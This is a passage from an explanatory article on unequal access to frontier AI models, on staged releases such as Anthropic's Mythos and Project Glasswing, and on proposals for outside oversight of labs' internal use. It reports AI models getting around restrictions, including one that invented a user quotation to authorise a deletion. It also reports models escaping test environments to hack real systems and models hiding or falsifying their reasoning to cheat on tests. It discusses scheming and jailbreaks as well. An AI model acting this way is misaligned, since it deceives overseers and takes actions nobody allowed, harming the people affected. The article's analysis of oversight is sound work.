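# Unequal access to the most capable AI models, and the concentration of AI expertise in a few companies

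## How a new model moves from training to public release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Frontier models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that train them, called frontier labs, use each new model for weeks or months before releasing it to the public. These labs also employ most of the people who know how to build these models.

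The leading labs in December 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their newest public models, all released in November, are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked them in that order in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

### Training

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed. The work begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet behave like an assistant. Few people outside the training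 team have any use for it, and outsiders learn that it exists only if the company announces it or somebody leaks it.

Further training, called post-training, makes the base model practical to use. Developers train it on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human raters judge some outputs, and automatic checks score others where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. Developers alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

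During training, developers save copies of the model, called snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report that accompanied those models in September, also mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm). Some outsiders are involved even this early. Anthropic engages crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers and to try to provoke bad ones.

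### Use by staff

Employees start working with a model before its final version exists. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model it built, for research, coding or other work, whether or not outsiders can use it too. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define the term more narrowly, as use exclusively within the company. The broader definition is more useful here because a lab keeps using its models after releasing them, often on different terms from its customers.

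Access to models inside a company can be broad. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can read a company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. They also describe employees who can rewrite the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour. Labs often use helpful-only versions for research, since they know who their users are and want the extra performance. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, adds that the insiders with privileged access may include other AI systems as well as people.

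The company sets its own limits at this stage. Anthropic monitors the content of its internal traffic, and in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses it found Fable 5.1 getting around a restriction to finish a task. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user. Before staff began wide use of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in February 2026, Anthropic held its first 24-hour review of whether a model might damage internal systems.

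Staff use also tests a new model. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 extensively in its daily research and engineering before release, and said this experience was the most significant factor in its judgement that the model could not replace its researchers. A rule that kept staff from using a new model until launch would deprive the lab of this evidence.

Hardly anyone outside the company knows about a model at this point. Internal use generates none of the user reports, press coverage or scrutiny by competitors that a public product does. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires quarterly summaries of internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify them. Some models never go beyond internal use. Anthropic has disclosed two, called Model 1 and Model 2, that it has no plans to release to the public.

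### Outside testers and selected users

Labs run most safety tests themselves and bring in outsiders for some. METR, an organisation that evaluates how well AI systems can do AI research, had ten business days with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release. It used the model through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model running on the company's machines. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR concluded that the model was probably more capable than any available to the public at the time. A small group of outsiders therefore knew that a stronger model existed, and roughly how strong it was, before the public did.

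Other testers have had less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by the blogger miclchen, reports that METR had seven days to test OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5, METR received a first version four weeks before release. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual figures may contain errors. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most kinds of serious risk.

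The company next releases the model to selected users. Under this practice, called staged access, wider groups get the model later or never. Sometimes the early release is a short trial. Customers with early access ran their own tests on Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026, and Anthropic published their feedback with the announcement. Sometimes the aim is to limit who can use a dangerous capability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use a model of this class, and released a public version less than three months later.

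That public version came with extra safeguards, and the split between public and restricted versions has lasted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, but organisations that want Mythos, which has looser safeguards, must apply through a verification programme for cybersecurity or the life sciences. Under this arrangement, the public knows about the model from the start, but most people don't have permission to use all of it.

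### General release and open weights

Once a model is generally released, anyone who accepts the terms and pays can use it through an app or an API. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Filters still apply. When they flagged a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answered instead. Claude Opus 4.8 handled flagged requests about cybersecurity, and Claude Opus 5 handled those about biology and AI research. Anthropic acknowledged that the cybersecurity filters would also block some harmless requests.

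The internal-public gap is the difference, in time or capability, between the best model a lab's staff can use and the best model the public can use. General release narrows this gap but does not necessarily close it. For example, a member of the public with a question about AI research could receive the older model's answer, while Anthropic's own researchers had been using the new model daily for months, or at least for the whole pre-release period.

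A company that keeps the model on its own machines can also withdraw it. The US government had earlier versions of Fable and Mythos withdrawn, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). An open-weight model cannot be withdrawn, because anyone can download its trained parameters (its weights) and run it. Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, release their models this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can alter these models, remove their safeguards more easily and run them where nobody monitors their use. Open-weight release gives outsiders the most freedom, provided they have the chips to run the model.

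### Why a delay arises without secrecy

Even if a lab had no wish to hide anything, its staff would have a new model before the public did. Testing takes about a month if the lab follows the European figure, and much of it cannot start early because testers need a version close to the final one. Safeguards also take time, and a more capable model needs better ones. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in its cybersecurity filters while it worked to make them more accurate. A more cautious company might have delayed the release until the filters were more accurate.

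Computing capacity also constrains public release. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips than serving a few thousand employees, and chips in use for customers are unavailable for training the next model. Developers have to build and test the product around the model as well. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat interface, content filters and web access. European rules require a detailed report when a developer places a general-purpose model on the market, and Anthropic maintains a compliance framework to meet both those rules and California's.

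Staff can start using the model before most of this is in place, because they can put up with a crude interface and the company can start with a small share of its chips. Internal use therefore comes first even if nobody decides to hold the model back.

Labs may also delay a release by choice. Stix and colleagues argue that labs have a growing reason to limit external release, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its maker when used internally than when sold as a product. Outsiders who see only the launch date cannot tell whether a lab held a model back for this reason or was doing ordinary preparation for release.

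### What insiders have

Insiders have the model, the computing power to run it at scale, and the knowledge of how the lab made it and what it can do. A measure that gives outsiders one of these may not give them the others.

The lab that develops a model can use it earlier than outsiders, with fewer restrictions and more control over its settings. How much work the model can do depends on the computing power available. At Fable 5.2's list price, a billion tokens of output cost $40,000, so a university group that wanted to run thousands of copies in parallel would soon run out of money. The lab pays only what the chips cost it, and can move them from customers to its own research when it likes.

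Knowledge is the hardest of the three for outsiders to observe. It includes training methods, failed experiments, and a sense of which tasks a new model handles well. Anthropic removed many of its indicators of faster AI research from the public version of its August 2026 risk report because it considered them sensitive. METR relied partly on a source of information it could not disclose when it assessed Mythos 5.1.

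General release gives the public a restricted form of the model. If the developer releases the weights openly, the public gets the whole model, but not the chips or the full details of how it was trained. A researcher who leaves a lab keeps their knowledge but loses access to the unreleased model and the lab's computing hardware.

### How a capabilities index works

Measuring how far one model is ahead of another requires a common scale. Single benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, work poorly over long periods because they can't distinguish between models that all score near 100%. A capabilities index combines many benchmark scores into one scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It is based on the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*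 (2025).

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the calculation gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. The steeper benchmark separates these two models better, but it is of little use for models far above or below its difficulty.

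Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from whatever scores exist. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to those two. The rate at which the best models improve can be used to convert a gap in points into a gap in time. If they gain 12 points a year, a lead of three points equals about three months.

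Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is high enough to justify a single index, but it still allows large differences on particular tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses this unevenness and warns that it is difficult to capture in a single metric.

Anthropic rates its models on the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). The AECI uses internal benchmark results, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 (95% confidence range 158.20 to 169.00) and Claude Opus 5 scored 160.73 (157.35 to 167.11). These ranges overlap too much for the index to show which model is better. However, METR found Mythos 5.1 markedly better than Opus 5 at one AI research task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, though it thought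 Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. Models with similar index scores can therefore differ more widely in AI research, the skill that matters most for building the next model. While a model remains internal, outsiders depend on the lab for most of the scores that go into any index.

### Five views

Some people want labs to keep their strongest models from the public until safeguards and defences are ready. Others would let labs use unreleased models internally if outside inspectors can examine that use. The stricter release-first rule would bar a lab from using a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use that model for a set time. People who trust competition expect it to force new models out quickly and keep the gap between internal and public models small without such a rule. Others see exclusive access as a danger to self-government, because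 a few people with far better AI than everyone else could escape the checks on their power.

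## The case for restricting the strongest models

Some capabilities are so dangerous that even a tiny rate of misuse matters. Suppose 100 million people use a model, and one in a million of them, or 100 people, wants to cause serious harm and gets past the safeguards. If the model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids, or help someone make a virus more dangerous, those 100 people could do enormous damage. A lab can reduce this number by building better safeguards or by letting fewer people use the model. People who favour restriction want labs to limit access until the safeguards are strong enough, and to admit defenders (the people who find and fix security flaws) first.

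Anthropic has set out this view in detail, and its handling of the model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 shows how the policy works in practice.

### Why defenders would go first

Much of the harm from misuse is hard to undo. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own machines, but it cannot take back stolen medical records, the design of a pathogen, or an exploit (a working method of attack through a particular flaw) that a customer has already written with the model's help. The usual software practice of releasing a product and correcting mistakes afterwards is therefore a poor fit for these risks.

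Supporters also doubt that safeguards will always hold. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants found no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought that ruling out universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch people before they used them at scale.

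In biology, a researcher and an attacker may ask a model for the same thing. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus that doctors use in gene therapy. Anthropic's models did better than specialised protein models, without training for the task. Somebody designing a dangerous virus could use the same skill.

The rest of the argument is that restricting a model gives defenders time to fix flaws. After someone finds a flaw, they have to check that it is real, the software's maintainers have to write a patch, and users have to install it. Attackers can exploit the flaw until then. If everyone received a powerful new model on the same day, attackers could start at once while defenders still had weeks of work to do. Security researchers already customarily keep a new flaw secret for 90 days to allow time for a fix.

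On this view, restriction helps only for a limited time. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its partners

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview widely since February 2026. The public first heard of it later, when a draft blog post leaked from a misconfigured publishing system. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the draft warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

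Anthropic announced the model on 7 April alongside Project Glasswing, a programme that gave access only to selected defenders outside the company. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had by then found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

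The launch partners were the cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), Apple, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to defend their own systems and open-source code, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. According to a page of third-party notes on the model's system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic monitored the partners for misuse but did not block their requests.

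The partners quickly found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

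Fixing the flaws went much more slowly, at least in open-source software, where the work usually falls to volunteers. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. By late May, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91% as real flaws but only 62% as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. More patches were expected because the 90-day window was still open, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

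Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they could work this quickly because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. If so, a head start is much more useful to a company with spare engineers than to an unpaid maintainer. Early access to the best model may also matter less than having someone available to write the patch.

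By October, about six months after the Glasswing announcement, the head start was running out. Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the partners' work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The blogger claudenews, in *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around "legit" cyber use* (2026), cites a much larger count, 129,000 verified findings by partners, but notes that verified flaws have not necessarily been fixed.

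The programme therefore supports part of the case for restriction. Defenders found a very large number of flaws before attackers had a comparable model, but it is much less clear that they fixed enough of them in time.

### How long Anthropic held the model back

Published figures for the delay differ. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, of the think tank IAPS, write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the model was available internally for at least six weeks before its announcement. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that implies a delay of about four months.

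The two figures measure different periods. Six weeks before 7 April is 24 February, which fits the start of wide staff use. Amodei counts from February, when Anthropic first had a model of this class, to June, when the public could first use one. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so the full delay was between three and a bit over four months, depending on the starting day in February. For the last nine weeks of that delay, the public knew about the model but only partners could use it.

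Two details complicate both figures. Many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it, so even the earlier period was not purely internal. The public received Fable 5, a later model of about the same strength, rather than Mythos Preview itself.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released the new model under two names in June. Everyone could use Fable 5, but filters called classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8. They did the same with apparent attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. This rerouting happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which didn't have the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic also planned to let a small number of biologists use a version without the biology filters. It began keeping all traffic to models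 of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

Anthropic itself made the final judgement that its safeguards were good enough for a general release, while it had a valuable product waiting. On 2 June it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. A week later, on 9 June, it announced that it had. The work may well have been almost finished on 2 June, and outside testers had tried to break the safeguards.

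After a suspension that the US government ordered in June, both versions returned, and the division between them became more elaborate. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up three levels of access in October, covering Mythos 5.1 and later models. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), explains the differences:

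- Defense Access is for work such as monitoring networks, responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Individual researchers can apply.
- Red Team Access is for simulated attacks on a client's systems, and only organisations can apply.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and the strictest checks. Existing Glasswing members moved to this level.

Users at every level must let Anthropic retain their data. According to the forum summary, Mythos 5.1 had been open only to some vetted organisations in the United States. The change therefore let many more people apply, including individuals. It also turned a temporary delay into a standing system of permissions, which now covers Mythos 5.2.

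OpenAI started a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Security professionals who verify their identity can use models with fewer restrictions on security work. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests, for the most closely vetted users. Ordinary GPT-5.4 was already public, so OpenAI was relaxing the limits on an existing product, whereas Anthropic had kept a whole model from the public.

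### Models that some employees never want to release

By November, some people in the labs were discussing a restriction with no end date. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely.

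They worried mainly about control, because the models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Part of the problem is that reinforcement learning also rewards a model for finding ways to cheat on its tests. Researchers used to catch cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but according to these sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or make it misleading.

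Some sources described the problems as fixable, while others called for the companies to stop training new models altogether. A proposal between these two positions was to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal deployment. A lab could still sell products for science, mathematics or business that draw on such a model, without releasing the model itself. Something like this has already happened in mathematics, where Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results from models that outsiders can't use. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with an unreleased version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems.

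An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model.

The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is an impression rather than a measurement. But the mathematical results are public, and they make it hard to doubt that both labs had models well ahead of their products in at least some fields.

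### What Anthropic delayed in November

Six days later Amodei published an essay that described several delays, and news outlets gave conflicting accounts of it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported a delay in training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) referred to the release in its headline but to training in its text. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) combined the release and training accounts, reporting that Anthropic was delaying a model's public release by six weeks.

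In fact there was both a training delay and a release pause. They were separate decisions, and the six weeks apply only to training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described four measures:

| Measure | Length | Stated reason | Effect on the internal-public gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start pre-training of the next model later | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection of the model's weights, and better alignment | None at first, because neither staff nor public has the model |
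| Pause the general release of new frontier models | Not stated | Classifiers against misuse were below the company's standard | Widens it |
| Limit staff use of one frontier model | Not stated | More testing, monitoring and controls | Narrows it |
| Wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later models | 14 days, as an experiment | A first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement | Narrows it slightly, for AI research only |

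(Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend.) The model whose pre-training Anthropic postponed does not exist yet, so it is not one of the models whose launch the company delayed. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that "we recently paused the general release of new frontier models", but he did not name the models or give dates. It is therefore unclear which launches were delayed, or whether the pause was still in force at the end of the month.

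Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks a substantial sacrifice because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Amodei said in a footnote that smaller-scale research was continuing and would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

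Outsiders can't easily check how much the delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that employees would expose such a trick. Investors did not seem to see the delay as a serious loss, since Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, though the rise may have had other causes.

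### The company that decides also gains

An obvious objection to restricting access is that a private company decides who may use a very powerful tool, and makes money from those it admits. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners of Project Glasswing, and they also sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. Google also builds rival frontier models. Organisations that were left out had to defend themselves with weaker models. claudenews thinks the company unavoidably becomes the judge of what counts as responsible security research, but still finds this "a lot of discretion".

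Anthropic answers that it chose partners by how many people they could protect. It estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. When Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the patch benefits, including people who will never get access to the model. I think this is the strongest reply, and it justifies starting with the makers of widely used software, but not leaving the choice to Anthropic. The company suggested in April that an independent body might be best placed to run such work in the medium term, but applicants to its October programme still had to apply to Anthropic.

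Amodei also denies that holding the model back was profitable. According to Constantin, he said that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting until June. That is plausible, because a few hundred partners are a small market compared with the general public, even at more than twice the later price of Fable 5. But Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, and a lab that cannot serve all its potential customers loses less by turning some away. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed.

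In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI risk, says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Voluntary restrictions also aren't binding. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company dropped a pledge to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds, partly because its competitors would continue anyway.

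### The risks that stay inside the lab

Restriction was designed to keep dangerous models from dangerous customers, but it doesn't stop a model from misbehaving while the lab's own staff are using or testing it. This happened repeatedly in the summer of 2026. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal testing environments, and that some of them hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. Mills attributes one of the most serious cases, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, to unreleased models. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. One of the incidents that led to the pause involved Mythos 5, the version available only to selected users.

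Keeping a model internal may even increase some risks. The model becomes a more valuable target for thieves, and fewer outsiders can notice its faults. Supporters of a release-first rule add that the lab can use the model to build a stronger one while withholding it.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company accepts much of this, and in the autumn it limited its own staff's use of one model. That makes the company's position more consistent, but it weakens the case for keeping models internal indefinitely. If employees can't control a model, withholding it from customers reduces the number of people who might misuse it but doesn't solve the harder problem of controlling it. The argument for restriction is strongest for a model that the lab can control and that criminals could misuse, which is roughly what Anthropic believed it had in April. For the models that worried Mills's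 sources, a lab would also need to show that its own use was safe. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers write a report arguing why their internal use of a model is safe whenever they start using one that is substantially more capable or riskier.

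## The case for internal use under outside inspection

A lab that says its own use of a model is safe has to convince others. Supporters of outside inspection would let labs use models that the public can't, as long as outsiders know what models the labs have, how they use them and what goes wrong. In stronger versions of this view, the government could also stop the labs from using them.

### From testing products to watching labs

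METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Somebody could steal the weights, or an employee could misuse the model. An AI agent with unintended goals could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. Early safety policies concentrated on testing a model before its public release. That approach suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but if staff have been using a model for months, a test shortly before launch comes too late to prevent these harms. The risk of theft also lasts as long as the weights exist, even if the model is switched off.

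METR wanted labs to forecast what a model would be able to do before training it, and to test it for dangerous capabilities before letting staff use it widely. It also asked them to secure the weights, monitor internal use and publish the rules they use to make these decisions. Strong protection for whistleblowers would help outsiders find out if a lab ignored its own rules.

The argument was partly about the public's right to know. People who know what AI can do can prepare for it. For example, someone who knows that a lab can fake a photograph of any scene will distrust a shocking picture that might otherwise have fooled them. METR acknowledged that secrecy gives a model some protection.

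Three months later, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed a system for governing internal use. They worried that a lab might unknowingly hand its research over to a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They also worried that a company might gain so much power from its internal AI that it could disrupt democratic government before anyone outside noticed.

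Under their plan, a lab would test each advanced model for scheming before staff used it, and would decide who may use it and for what, possibly using security clearances. A new oversight board and a new internal deployment team would supervise these decisions. The lab would also write a system card before internal use began, instead of at launch, describing the model's capabilities, test results and safety measures. The card would go only to cleared staff and relevant government agencies. In exchange, the government might help the lab with energy supplies and security.

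Stix and colleagues addressed these recommendations to companies, so the plan relied on labs adopting them voluntarily. Governments would have learned about dangerous models without gaining a way to stop anything.

### What a lab would report

By 2026, rules in California, New York and the European Union covered risks from internal use, but left open much of what the reports should contain. Maheshwari and colleagues designed a standard report on new internal models to satisfy all three sets of rules. The report can usually focus on the lab's most capable or most dangerous model. Most of the findings could appear in a public summary, while signs that an insider might abuse the model would mainly go to regulators in confidence.

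Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, went through the possible contents item by item. They include models that are also on sale, as long as the lab uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or producing training data. These are the main items they would have labs report:

| Subject | What the lab would report | Why it matters |
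|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on AI research tasks, and their share of the computing power the lab spends on running models internally | Reveals jumps in ability and how fast the lab is automating its research |
| Usage | The tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Indicates how much harm an error or sabotage could do |
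| Safeguards | Monitoring and controls, attempts to defeat them, and results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Lets outsiders find weaknesses that the lab missed |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how staff can report incidents | Reveals whether a few insiders have unchecked control |

If a lab will not report everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, the capability gap between its internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of training changes that a human expert reviews. Regular reports would let outsiders track the capability gap, which they now have to piece together from leaks and occasional announcements.

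Labs would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. If little had changed, a short confirmation of the last report could be enough. A fixed schedule matters because reports tied to product launches would miss work that never leads to a product.

A lab could still understate the risks. Charnock and colleagues think it has little reason to, because regulators could later use the written record against it. But this deterrent works only if the truth comes out, which is most doubtful when nobody outside the lab can examine the model. Outsiders can find problems when a lab gives them access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

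### Amodei's five principles

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further than written reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents went after targets unrelated to their task.

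Amodei proposed that every frontier lab admit embedded evaluators, a team of outsiders with continuing access close to an employee's. They would check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for a law, and in October it gave a team from METR such access.

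His November essay turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the principles:

1. Labs would assess the risks every time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally. They would publicly disclose serious incidents and share key sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators.
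2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block a public release, a training run or internal use, following a defined procedure.
3. Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period would have to pass before a lab could use a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models.
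5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The most novel part is the waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Amodei does not object to labs using AI to filter training data and speed up calculations on their chips, as they have for years. But he thinks a model may soon be able to build its successor, and that successor the next, without any human understanding the work, and that no company should allow this. The wait would slow the cycle down. He called it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

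Anthropic's own experimental wait is only 14 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said that the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next.

### A model finished on 1 March

Suppose a lab starts training a much stronger model in December, finishes it on 1 March and wants staff to use it widely from 8 March. If METR's tests, the reporting standards and Amodei's principles all applied, with a 60-day wait, the schedule would look like this:

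| Date | What the lab does | Who learns about it |
|---|---|---|
| December | Assesses the risks of the training run | Evaluators and regulators |
| December to 1 March | Trains the model while embedded evaluators watch | Evaluators |
| By 8 March | Tests for dangerous capabilities, then reports what the model can do, how staff will use it and why that is safe | Regulators and evaluators in detail, the public in summary |
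| 30 April | May start using the model to improve its successor, and reports the new use | Regulators and evaluators in detail, the public in summary |
| By 29 July | Files its next regular report | Regulators and evaluators in detail, the public in summary |

The public would also hear about any serious incident. Research with the new model could begin on 15 March under Anthropic's current rule, or on 30 May with a 90-day wait.

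Until then, staff could test the model or use it for other work, and the lab could sell it if the government did not object. Researchers would carry on with the previous model. Because the wait starts when training ends, the lab could use the new model for research on 30 April even if it never intended to release it, which a release-first rule would forbid.

The wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might improve its models in many small steps and argue that none of them counts. It is also hard to separate research that makes the next model stronger from research that makes it safer, because some work, such as finding a better way to detect cheating during training, could do both.

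### Who controls the inspectors

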